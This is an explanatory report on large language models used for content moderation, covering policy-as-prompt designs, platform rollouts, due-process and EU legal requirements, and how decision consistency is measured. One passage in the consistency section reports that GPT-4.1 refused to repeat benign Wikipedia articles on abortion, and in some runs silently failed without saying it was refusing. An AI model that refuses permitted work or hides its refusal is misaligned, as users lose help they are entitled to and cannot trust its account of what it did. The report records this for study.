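# Can language models moderate content with consistency, transparency and appeal rights?

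## How does a language model moderate content?

Content moderation means deciding whether a post or account breaks a service's rules or the law, and what to do about it. On a large platform, a trust and safety department writes the rules and oversees their enforcement, while contractors and software handle individual cases. For years that software consisted mainly of filters, which match known words or files, and classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to score a post for one fixed category such as hate speech. Platforms are now adding large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions. An LLM can take a rule written in ordinary English, along with the post, and return a decision with a reason.

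Users expect human moderators to treat similar cases the same way and to correct their mistakes. Whether a model can meet these expectations depends a good deal on the stage of the process at which it is used and the information it receives.

### One post, from detection to appeal

Suppose a user of a social network writes this post, with the slur spelled out: "A man on the bus called my neighbour a [slur] this morning and nobody said a word. Shame on all of us." The network bans slurs but lets people quote them to condemn them, so her post breaks no rule.

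The first stage is detection. Another user may report the post, or software may flag it; a word filter would catch it immediately because it contains the word. In review, a person or a model compares the post with the rule. The platform can then leave the post alone, remove it, label it, limit its reach or suspend the account. If it takes action against her post, it should send her a notice with the reason, and she can appeal, asking for a new review and a reversal if the decision was wrong. TikTok describes much the same sequence, using both automation and human moderators, in a filing with the state of California.

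LLMs can help at almost any of these points. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of industry practice and research, reports that running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive. Platforms therefore tend to save it for ambiguous content, such as sarcasm, that smaller models handle badly. Later in the process, an LLM can summarise a long thread for a human reviewer or draft the explanation sent to the user. It can also label examples for training a smaller classifier. A company that announces "AI moderation" may mean any of these jobs, and in several of them a person still makes the decision.

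Whether the quoted slur is judged in context depends as much on the lightweight filter that runs before the LLM as on the LLM itself. The LLM can consider the context only if the filter passes along posts that contain the word instead of deleting them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a system used inside the company that passes posts along in this way, in which small, fast classifiers, tuned to miss very little, select the content that a slower reasoning model then examines.

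### A score or a written rule

To build a classifier, a platform gives its guidelines to human annotators, who label thousands of posts. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained classifier gives any post *x* a score *s(x)*, usually between 0 and 1, and the platform acts when the score reaches a threshold *t* that it chooses. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (action against posts that break no rule), while raising it produces more false negatives (violations that stay up).

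The policy itself is not an input to this calculation. As OpenAI explains, the classifier has to infer it from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common. If most of the training posts that contained a certain slur were abusive, the word alone raises the score. The classifier applies the exemption for quotation only to the extent that annotators labelled enough quotations as harmless. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of how moderation systems treat slurs that communities have reclaimed, cites many studies in which hate speech classifiers relied too much on the presence of a term and too little on how it was used.

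An LLM computes a decision from two inputs, *d(p, x)*, where *p* is the text of the policy. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper by staff of the music service Spotify, named the technique after the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives a model to work from. An invented policy for the bus post might run:

> Rule 4: slurs
> 4.1 A slur is a word that demeans people for their race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation.
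> 4.2 Remove a post that uses a slur to attack a person or group.
> 4.3 Keep a post that quotes a slur to report or condemn its use.
> 4.4 Escalate a post to a human reviewer if its text does not make clear which clause applies.

Below the policy the developer adds an instruction and the post:

> Apply Rule 4 to the following post. Answer REMOVE, KEEP or ESCALATE, name the clause that decides the case, and give your reasons in one sentence.

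And the model might return:

> KEEP. Clause 4.3. The author repeats a word that another passenger used and criticises the people who let it pass.

If the platform decides that users must mask slurs even in quotation, someone rewrites clause 4.3 and the model applies the new rule from the next post onward. A classifier would need new labels and new training for the same change. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data after a change of guidelines is often impractical, so a classifier can keep enforcing a rule that the platform has dropped.

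Working systems are much like the invented one. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documentation describes software that gives the model the policy as its standing instruction, with a short addition telling it to end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, another developers' guide, lists allow, block and escalate as the common outcomes, with an optional severity grade and an optional short rationale.

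### General models, specialised models and hosted services

A platform can prompt a general-purpose model, the kind that also writes emails and code, with a moderation policy. It can instead install a model trained for moderation, or send posts to a vendor's service that returns scores. These options differ in who writes the rule and how much of the decision a user could see.

| System | What goes in | What comes back | Where the rule sits |
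|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose LLM | Policy and post | Whatever the prompt requests, including a reason | In the prompt |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Policy and post | Decision and reasoning | In the prompt |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Policy and post | Probability of a violation, no reason | In the prompt |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Post | Safe or unsafe, with a hazard category | In a public list of 14 hazards |
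| WildGuard (AllenAI) | A chatbot request and reply | Three yes-or-no answers, no category | In the training data |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Post | A score for each category | In the vendor's categories and training data |

Chance and Chang describe how each of these systems except gpt-oss-safeguard works. ShieldGemma sits between the two designs. It takes a written policy but outputs a number, based on the relative weight it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Chance and Chang counted anything above 0.5 as a violation. Llama Guard 3 uses hazard definitions from MLCommons, a standards group. Its hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics, and on a fair reading the bus post does neither. WildGuard's makers intended it for conversations with chatbots. It reports no category, so a platform that relied on it could not tell the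 user which rule she had broken. OpenAI's hosted service has public category definitions, but the score at which a post comes down is not public.

When Chance and Chang supplied fuller definitions in the audit, only the systems with the policy in the prompt responded to them. That is a strong reason for a platform with its own rules to prefer those systems.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model, in October 2025 in two sizes, with weights that anyone may download and alter. The company developed it from an internal tool, which it had trained by rewarding answers that matched human experts' judgements on policy questions. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the reasoning model, and that the reasoning model takes more time and computing power for each post.

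### Writing a rule for a machine

Under the older method, annotators tried out a vague rule on hypothetical cases and reported the gaps before it was enforced. When one of them misread it, thousands of other labels diluted the mistake. Palla and colleagues point out that a policy prompt lacks these safeguards, since the text must convey the whole meaning, with no dataset between the wording and the decision. A writer can check the prompt only indirectly, by running it on posts that experts have already judged and counting how often the answers agree. Labelled examples are therefore still necessary, but for testing instead of training.

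When OpenAI introduced a set of ready-made policies on teenage safety, it said that experienced teams often struggle to turn broad goals into precise rules. Clause 4.3 of the invented policy covers a user who quotes a slur to condemn it, but not one who quotes it without comment. Human moderators could ask a colleague and settle the point for everyone, but a model has to decide again with each such post, unless the policy's writer has foreseen the case or clause 4.4 sends it to a person.

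The layout of a written policy also affects a model's decisions. Palla and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 requests that users had typed into a music platform's playlist generator. Moderators had labelled each request as harmless or as falling under a category such as hate or self-harm. The model received the same policies in several styles, and it was most accurate when they had bullet points and sections and least accurate when they were wordy. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.90 and 78.97 percent, yet they led to different answers on some of the same requests. Two prompts that are each wrong about 21 percent of the time could in principle disagree on as many as 42 percent of cases. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and playlist requests are not political arguments, so the accuracy figures are a poor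 guide to how a platform would perform in late 2026. But with any model, prompts that have the same average accuracy can still disagree on individual cases.

Adding facts and examples to the policies raised accuracy overall, but unevenly across categories. A policy team that watches these numbers will be tempted to write the rules the model handles best. Palla and colleagues fear that blanket rules will replace exceptions that require judgement. They compare the likely result with the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, which pressured local stations to follow one national standard. They have no data to support this prediction. The bus post illustrates the risk, though, because an outright ban on the word is much simpler to enforce than one with an exemption for condemnation. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) makes the related objection that a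 prompt by itself leaves out the deliberation and appeals through which communities work out what their rules mean.

When a decision goes wrong, the fault may lie in the policy's wording, the model's handling of it or an interaction between the two. The policy writer, the prompt engineer and the model's maker all contributed to the decision. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, like the version history programmers keep for code. Someone reviewing an appeal could then at least find out which text was in force when the decision was made. They concede that recording changes as small as a comma is a burden, but their own experiment suggests that such changes can affect outcomes.

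### How far platforms have gone

The largest known shift is at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In May 2025 the radio station WYSU (2025) quoted a company report that LLMs were starting to outperform people in select policy areas. Meta was also using them to clear posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rule, which left reviewers more time for the rest. Clearing posts this way poses little risk to people whose posts are innocent, because a mistake only leaves up a post that breaks a rule.

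Meta (2026) went further in March 2026, announcing that over the next few years it would bring "more advanced AI systems" into enforcement across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. The announcement never uses the term "large language model", but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are based on such models, and named Accenture among the firms that had supplied human reviewers. Meta planned to use AI for repetitive reviews of graphic material and for areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still make the most serious decisions, including those on appeals over disabled accounts. On a policy page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised that before deployment each system would have to perform consistently better than existing methods in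 tests against the company's most experienced reviewers.

By June, LLMs had replaced people for half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted them to handle 90% of requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026. These figures cover only work that would otherwise have gone to a person and exclude posts that older automation handled alone, so LLMs do not necessarily make half of all Meta's moderation decisions. Meta said its models make fewer errors than human reviewers, but some employees complained that the rollout was too fast and the measurement was inadequate. Meta also told staff to move from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. With policy-as-prompt, changing the model can change decisions even if the rules stay the same.

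*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a November Guardian report in which one employee described the human moderation staff as "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people.

Some of Meta's automated mistakes don't come from a language model applying a content rule. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Instagram suspended the account of an American protest coalition in October. Meta blamed network security software that had detected bursts of automated reading.

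Global Dating Insights, citing TikTok's European transparency report for the second half of 2025, reports that the company's systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review. This figure calls for the same caution because it covers every kind of automation, not just language models. In its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*, TikTok said only that it was "piloting" LLMs to improve accuracy and speed.

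Reddit leaves more of the choice to its users. Its volunteer moderators have long relied on Automod, a tool that looks for set words and patterns. In August 2026 the company announced Rules Hub. According to The Next Web (2026), it uses LLMs to judge whether a post fits the intent of a community's rule and will eventually replace Automod's enforcement functions. Android Authority (2026) reported that Reddit had tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities, that it is optional, and that moderators decide whether it flags suspect posts for review or removes them. In a community that chose flagging, a person would look at the bus post before anything happened to it.

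As these systems spread, Google's Jigsaw unit is closing Perspective API, a well-known classifier it launched in 2017 as a free service that scores comments for toxicity. The service handled 500 million requests a day, according to an old press release reprinted by SalesTechStar. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the last day of service at 31 December 2026 and offers no help with migration. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, users who asked what to do next were advised to switch to LLMs. Researchers will also lose a tool they use, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann et al., 2026) draws lessons from the closure for measurement in language research and the evaluation of LLMs.

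### Why platforms want it

The most obvious reason to automate moderation is volume. Users upload more than 100 million videos to TikTok every day, according to News Trends' *How AI helps TikTok moderate more than 100 million daily uploads* (2026). If only one in a hundred needed a one-minute review by a person, the company would have to fill about 2,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

An LLM costs less than human reviewers but more than a classifier, so it tends to replace the reviewers and leave the first pass to cheaper software. The Financial Times report put Meta's possible savings in the billions of dollars. Its sources thought Meta wanted the money for its AI investments, but Meta denies that this is the motive. EMARKETER's *TikTok reduces human oversight as AI drives moderation at scale*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported hundreds of layoffs at TikTok in Britain as the company moved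 moderation to AI.

Wider language coverage is another attraction. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. However, covering a language does not mean moderating it well. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English.

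Rules written as text are also faster to change. OpenAI reports that it can update a policy in its internal tool faster than it could retrain a classifier, and that it often launches products with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns the risks. A platform facing a new slur or scam could likewise update its rules quickly.

Finally, an LLM that reviews graphic posts spares someone from having to look at them, though people had to see such material to train the models. Moderators and annotators spend their days with the worst material that users produce, often for low pay. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a 2023 Time investigation, which found that contractors in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling extreme content to train an earlier ChatGPT model. Using LLMs for this work can also take away these workers' income. More than 1,000 annotators in Kenya lost their jobs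 when Meta abruptly ended a large contract in February 2026.

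## What does due process require of a moderator?

Suppose the network removes the bus post after all, even though its author quoted a slur to condemn it, which the rules allow. Lawyers would treat what the company owes her as a question of due process, meaning the steps an authority must follow when it decides against someone.

Her case illustrates five requirements. She could have followed the rule only if she was able to read and understand it before she posted. The network must treat like cases alike, because if it leaves up an identical post by someone else, something other than the rule has decided her case. The moderator should have no stake in the outcome and no bias towards either side. She needs reasons so that she can tell whether to reword the post or contest the decision. And since a system that handles millions of posts will get some of them wrong, someone must be able to review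 the decision and change it.

A platform can meet several of these requirements and still treat people badly. For example, it could publish an excellent rule and explain every removal, but enforce the rule only against supporters of one party.

### Voluntary principles and human rights

The best-known voluntary standard is the Santa Clara Principles, in which a coalition of human-rights organisations and academics asked companies in 2018 for comprehensive numbers about moderation, clear notice to affected users and a robust appeals process (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018). Twelve major companies, including Apple, Meta, Google and Reddit, endorsed the principles. According to the consultation report on the Santa Clara Principles, only Reddit had fully implemented them by the time the coalition came to revise them.

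The 2021 revision sets much more demanding standards for automation. Companies should let automated tools remove posts or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the tools' quality and accuracy, and they should publish success rates for different languages and types of content. A notice should identify the exact clause of the company's rules and explain how the company found the post. A person or panel that had no part in the first decision and knows the language and culture involved should review any appeal, including new information from the user. The principles don't define "sufficiently high confidence" numerically, so a company can claim it at almost any level of accuracy. The digital-rights group EFF, which helped write the principles, concluded in 2026 that many such safeguards "have yet to be fully realized".

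International human-rights law applies a stricter test to states that restrict speech. A restriction must meet the requirement of legality, which means it rests on a rule that people can find and understand well enough to follow. It must also serve a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. The state should choose the least intrusive measure that works, and the harm to speech should not outweigh the benefit. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its most difficult decisions, holds the company to these standards as well as to Meta's own rules and stated values.

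*Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) describes two cases from Meta's Oversight Board. In the first, Meta had removed a post with a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, under a rule against support or praise for dangerous individuals. The Board found that the rule was too vague to meet the requirement of legality, because it gave no examples of "support" or "praise" and no list of the individuals. In the second, Facebook had removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot". The removal followed the rule on insults to a person's character, but the Board reversed it because it violated Meta's values and human-rights law. A language model that followed that rule perfectly would have made the same mistake.

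Due process also requires proportionate penalties. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) recommends labels for some misleading altered videos, since a label informs viewers and leaves the video up. It also describes how a classifier, not a language model, removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms. The post showed bare nipples, which Meta allows for medical purposes, and had the words "Breast Cancer" at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved the software's ability to read text in images. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the system would previously have removed. The Board also wants people who appeal to be able to explain that a post was satire, awareness-raising or condemnation.

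### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Procedural justice, a theory from social psychology, holds that people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it decides, so someone who loses after a fair hearing may still obey the authority's rules in future. Tom Tyler, the psychologist most closely associated with the theory, traces these judgements to four things: whether people had a say, and whether the authority was neutral, treated them with respect and seemed to have trustworthy motives.

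Some evidence from online services fits the theory. Huang cites research in which users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have posts removed later. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) thought users could respect a policy they disliked if they believed the platform had made and enforced it fairly.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) describes an experiment in which American Facebook users saw moderation decisions attributed at random to contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. They considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision affected their judgment of legitimacy more than who had made it.

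Users' acceptance is also a poor test of whether a process is fair. One participant in *Content Moderation Futures* observed that efforts to make moderation work better often have little to do with efforts to improve how people see it. A language model can produce a polite, fluent explanation for any decision, including a wrong one, so a satisfied user may have been misled. Tests of the five requirements should therefore measure what the system does, with user surveys as a supplement.

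### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) turns many of these expectations into legal duties. It covers a platform's own rules as well as illegal content. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. Five articles in the legal text from the Council of the European Union apply directly to a case like the bus post, though the smallest firms are exempt from some of them.

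Article 14 requires a service to explain in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language" what it restricts and how it moderates, including any algorithmic decision-making and human review. The service must also tell users about significant changes to its terms. When it enforces those terms, it must act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and take account of users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. This duty applies much of the human-rights test to private companies.

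A platform that gives its policy to a language model as a prompt has two sets of rules, the public terms and the prompt, and Article 14 does not expressly require it to publish the prompt. If someone deletes the exemption for quoted slurs from the prompt but leaves it in the public terms, the platform could remove the bus post even though its author followed the only rule she could see. A regulator could argue that such enforcement is not diligent, but Article 14 does not specifically address the problem.

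Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year. The platform must state how many complaints it received, what they were about, how long it typically took to decide them and how many decisions it reversed. For automated tools it must describe their purposes and safeguards and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) objects that the word "accuracy" is too loose and proposes reading it as two measures, precision and recall:

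> precision = rightly removed posts ÷ all removed posts
>
> recall = rightly removed posts ÷ all posts that break the rule

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts break a rule, and that a system removes 120 posts, 80 of them rightly. Its precision is 67 percent and its recall is 80 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is 99.4 percent, only slightly higher than the 99 percent that a system would score by removing nothing.

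Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons. Whenever a platform removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account for breaking the law or its terms, it must explain the decision by the time the restriction begins. The main exceptions are spam and users whose contact details the platform does not have. The statement has to cover:

- what the platform did, and for how long and in which territory, where relevant;
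- the facts and circumstances it relied on;
- any use of automation to find the post or decide the case;
- the law or contractual term in question, and why the post conflicts with it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The article refers only to "automated means", so a platform can apparently comply without saying whether it used a word filter, a classifier or a language model. The duty to give the facts "relied on" is more demanding. It requires a faithful explanation, which names the factors that actually produced the decision rather than a plausible reason composed afterwards.

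Under Article 20, the author has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. People who reported a post can complain too if the platform leaves it up. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and explain the outcome.

None of these articles prevents a machine from making the first decision alone. On appeal, Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars the platform from automating them entirely. A language model may therefore summarise a complaint or recommend a result, but how much the human must do is less clear. An employee who approved hundreds of recommendations an hour without reading the posts would technically be supervising, but would provide little of the protection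 the rule is meant to give.

The author can take the dispute to an out-of-court body under Article 21, either after the platform refuses to restore the post or without complaining to it first. A national regulator certifies these bodies. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of both platforms and users, and their members' pay may not depend on who wins. A decision normally takes no more than 90 days, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if the platform loses, it covers the body's fees. The platform does not have to obey the decision, and the user can still go to court.

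### The United States and China

American law gives her much less. The First Amendment protects speech only from the government, so it gives her no right to post on a private platform. It also protects the platform. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms make expressive choices when they use their own standards to decide what appears in a feed. The case concerned laws in Texas and Florida that, among other things, required large platforms to explain removals to the users affected. The Court sent both laws back to lower courts to consider whether the duty to explain would unduly burden the platforms' speech. A requirement much like Article 17 could therefore be challenged as unconstitutional.

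Rules about the content of decisions are even less likely to survive in court. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) argues that bright-line regulation of acceptable speech is unlikely to survive in the Supreme Court. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek told Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show* that the government could not even tell platforms what error rate to achieve or which type of error to prefer. For most American users, due process depends on what a company chooses to offer.

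Douek says that the Chinese government employs many people to police speech and also threatens companies that don't follow its preferences. Douek observes that moderation is simple when nobody minds false positives. Censors could suppress discussion of the tennis player Peng Shuai's disappearance by blocking every mention of tennis, including posts by parents organising after-school activities. Such a ban would be consistent but would fail people in nearly every other way.

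### Huang's case for legitimacy over accuracy

Huang argues that a platform's main goal in using a language model as a moderator should be to make its use of power more legitimate. Most research on these models instead measures how often they are right.

Researchers judge whether a model is right by comparing its decisions with human judgements, but people disagree about some posts, and then it is unclear whose answer should count. Huang points to the US Supreme Court, which decided 43 free-speech cases in 20 years, with dissents in 26 of them. The Court takes cases because they are difficult, so its dissent rate is a poor guide to how often people disagree about ordinary posts. Still, the dissents show that careful, well-informed people can reach different answers from the same facts and rules.

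Huang also argues that, even where the right answer is clear, high average accuracy can hide an unjust pattern of errors. A platform could be right 99.99 percent of the time and still be unfair if most of its mistakes fell on gay users or a racial minority. The whole system therefore must be consistent and predictable and must distribute its errors fairly.

Huang then separates easy cases from hard ones and gives four reasons a case may be hard. First, the facts may be unclear. "William is such a Cheesehead" may be affectionate from an American football fan, but a Dutch reader may recognise it as a wartime slur. Second, the rule may be vague, as in the Goebbels case. Third, two rules may conflict, as when Facebook removed the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War under its ban on child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance. Fourth, the wording of a rule may defeat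 its purpose, as with "cowardly bot".

The final premise is that platforms limit a basic freedom, though no constitution authorises them to do so and no voter elected them. Most people think social media companies have too much power, including 84 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans, according to a 2024 poll cited by Monteiro (2026). Huang concludes that platforms must earn acceptance. In easy cases, they can do so with correct, fast and transparent decisions. In hard cases, where no result will satisfy everyone, they need good reasons and a process in which the user can take part.

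Huang considers language models slower and more expensive than classifiers on easy cases and worse than trained experts on hard ones. Their best role is to help by picking out hard cases, finding context for human reviewers, drafting explanations and discussing objections with users.

Huang's doubts about speed and cost look dated now that language models handle half of Meta's review requests. The line between easy and hard cases is also less firm than Huang's argument requires. The bus post is easy for anyone who reads it alongside an exemption for condemnation, but a classifier that reacts to the slur will get it wrong, and a system that treats the post as easy may never show it to a person. Huang suggests sorting cases by the model's confidence, but concedes that models tend to be overconfident.

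Huang's proposal about explanations has a more serious weakness. A language model would write the justification for a decision that a person or a classifier has already made, but unless the reviewer has recorded the actual reasons, the model can only guess at them. Huang accepts that a convincing but misleading explanation is not a valid justification, which undermines the case for having models explain other people's decisions. The broader point still stands, because an accuracy score does not measure whether a user received honest reasons or a fair review.

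### Can due process work for billions of decisions?

Douek doubts that more hearings and explanations for individual users are the answer. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that enforcement at the scale of large platforms is probabilistic and will always involve error. In an interview, Douek guessed that Facebook had made about 300,000 takedown decisions since the conversation began. A platform handling that many decisions can't spend months on each one, as a court can, so it has to choose which kinds of mistakes it would rather make.

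Appeals also give a distorted picture of those mistakes. Douek cites an Oversight Board report in which 20 people contested the removal of their own posts for every one who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, so the ratio doesn't show that Facebook was 20 times worse at taking posts down than at leaving them up. It does mean that a system built around appeals will mostly correct wrongful removals. The correction may also come long after the conversation has moved on, and Douek has seen no data showing that a human reviewer will necessarily be more accurate.

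Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, wants regulators to focus on the choices platforms make before any case arises. Companies would publish plans for enforcing their rules and submit to audits. They would also separate moderators from the staff who lobby governments or pursue growth, because those staff have reasons to protect some users and posts. This separation could prevent many biased decisions that would otherwise have to be corrected one appeal at a time. Canada's proposed Online Harms Act, introduced in February 2024, likewise relied on assessing the risks of whole systems, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

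Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, objects to how Douek separates systemic matters from individual ones. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Klonick writes that a system is "both the ocean and the wave". An audit showing that a platform is usually right would not restore the bus post or lift a penalty from its author's account, so she would still have a claim of her own.

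Platforms also handle far fewer appeals than moderation decisions. The European Commission counts 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed to platforms over about two years. If a person spent five minutes on each, platforms would need about 3,800 full-time reviewers in total. That would be expensive, but companies of this size could afford it, whereas they could not come close to having people review every original decision.

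Language models bring the two positions closer together. A mistake by one of thousands of contractors may be due to tiredness, but if the same model and prompt are used for every post, a mistake on the bus post will probably recur on similar posts, and one successful appeal can expose it. The platform then has to correct the prompt and look for other posts it wrongly removed. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) would go further and build disagreement into the software, with separate functions and "contesting algorithms" modelled on the opposing sides in a trial. Such a system could catch some errors even when no user complains, which would partly answer Douek's worry about who appeals.

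### What would count as meeting each requirement

Individual rights and system-level checks catch different failures, so each requirement needs a test of both kinds.

| Requirement | What the user should receive | What the platform should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| A clear rule known in advance | Public wording that lets her predict the result in ordinary cases, and notice of changes | The prompt matches the public rule, and a log records each version |
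| Like treatment of like cases | The same decision as others whose posts differ only in ways the rule ignores | A low flip rate, meaning that repeated or equivalent posts seldom get different decisions |
| An impartial decider | A decision free of political or commercial favour | Similar error rates across political sides and social groups, and moderators shielded from lobbying and growth staff |
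| Reasons | The clause, the facts relied on and the part played by automation | Evidence that the stated factors really affect the model's decisions |
| A review that can change the result | A chance to add context, and a new reviewer with the power to restore the post | Checks on decisions that nobody appealed, and corrections to the rule or prompt after repeated errors |

The DSA and the Santa Clara Principles set no pass mark for most of these measures. Human moderators also contradict one another, so it is fairest to compare a language model with the reviewers or classifier it replaces, on the same posts, rather than with perfection. But a few measures do not depend on any comparison. If the person who wrote the bus post receives no reasons, or if nobody who hears her appeal can restore the post, the platform has failed her even if its model is more accurate than the people it replaced.

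## Do language models decide similar cases alike?

A second passenger might have posted about the same incident on the bus: "Some man used a [slur] against a woman on my bus today. Disgusting." Both passengers quote the slur to condemn it, so a network that keeps one post should keep the other. Consistency in this sense means making the same decision in cases that do not differ in any way that matters under the rule. Researchers test for it by changing something that should not matter and counting how often the decision changes. There are five such tests for language models.

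| What changes | What stays the same | Example with the bus post |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeat run) | Post, policy and model | The author deletes her post by accident and puts it up again |
| The wording | The meaning | The second passenger's version, or a reworded policy |
| The group | The rest of the statement | The slur refers to a religion instead of a race |
| The model | Post and policy | Two networks share a rule but use different vendors |
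| The date | Post, policy and the model's name | The vendor updates the model overnight |

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of paired runs on the same or an equivalent post that end in different decisions. Suppose a model removes a certain post with probability *p* on each run. Two runs disagree if the model removes the post and then keeps it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or keeps it and then removes it, which has the same probability. Therefore:

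> chance that two runs disagree = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a model gives one of two possible verdicts with probability 0.9, two independent runs on the same case still disagree 18 percent of the time. They disagree about 2 percent of the time at 0.99, and 50 percent of the time, the maximum, at 0.5.

The same average flip rate can describe very different systems. At a rate of 2.8 percent, a model might reach its usual decision about 98.6 percent of the time on every post, or it might never change its decision on 94.4 percent of posts and choose at random, with even odds, on the other 5.6 percent. The second system is much less fair to the people whose posts are decided at random.

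Raw agreement is also misleading when most posts are harmless, because two systems that keep nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Imagine two models that judge the same 1,000 posts and remove 50 each.

| | Model B removes | Model B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A removes** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
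| **Model A keeps** | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two models agreed on 960 posts, or 96 percent. If each had picked its 50 posts at random, they would still have agreed on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 96 percent agreement would not reassure users whose posts come down, because both models removed only 30 of the 70 posts that at least one of them removed.

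### Running the same post again

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of one, a model that gives REMOVE a probability of 70 percent will choose it in about 70 percent of runs. At zero, it should always choose the most likely word.

Most repeat tests find high but imperfect agreement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research on early versions of ChatGPT's models, in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time. Those tests covered several tasks besides moderation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran three older models three times each on hate speech datasets and also found high consistency, but the results were generally less stable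 when the definition of hate speech included exceptions. That matters for the bus post, which stays up only because of an exception.

A model's explanations also stay similar when it judges the same post again. In Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs, which ran each post three times, the explanations scored above 0.95 out of 1 for textual similarity. But explanations from different models also scored about 0.91, so a high score is not hard to get. The score also does not measure how often the decision itself changed.

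Averages like these hide large differences between texts. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia articles and recorded when they refused. This tests the limits that AI companies place on their own products, not decisions about users' posts, but the model is still deciding whether a text is acceptable. They tested four articles 100 times each on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, so by the formula above two runs would disagree 37.5 percent of the time. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times, and in the other 12 runs it neither repeated the text nor said that it was refusing.

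The researchers suggest that the model may be less consistent on texts near the boundary of what it accepts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) supports this with tests of how hardware and processing conditions affect a model's word probabilities. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A holiday photograph or an obvious threat will probably get the same decision every time, but chance is more likely to affect decisions on borderline posts, where users have the most to gain from a careful reading of the rule.

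### Does fixing the randomness solve the problem?

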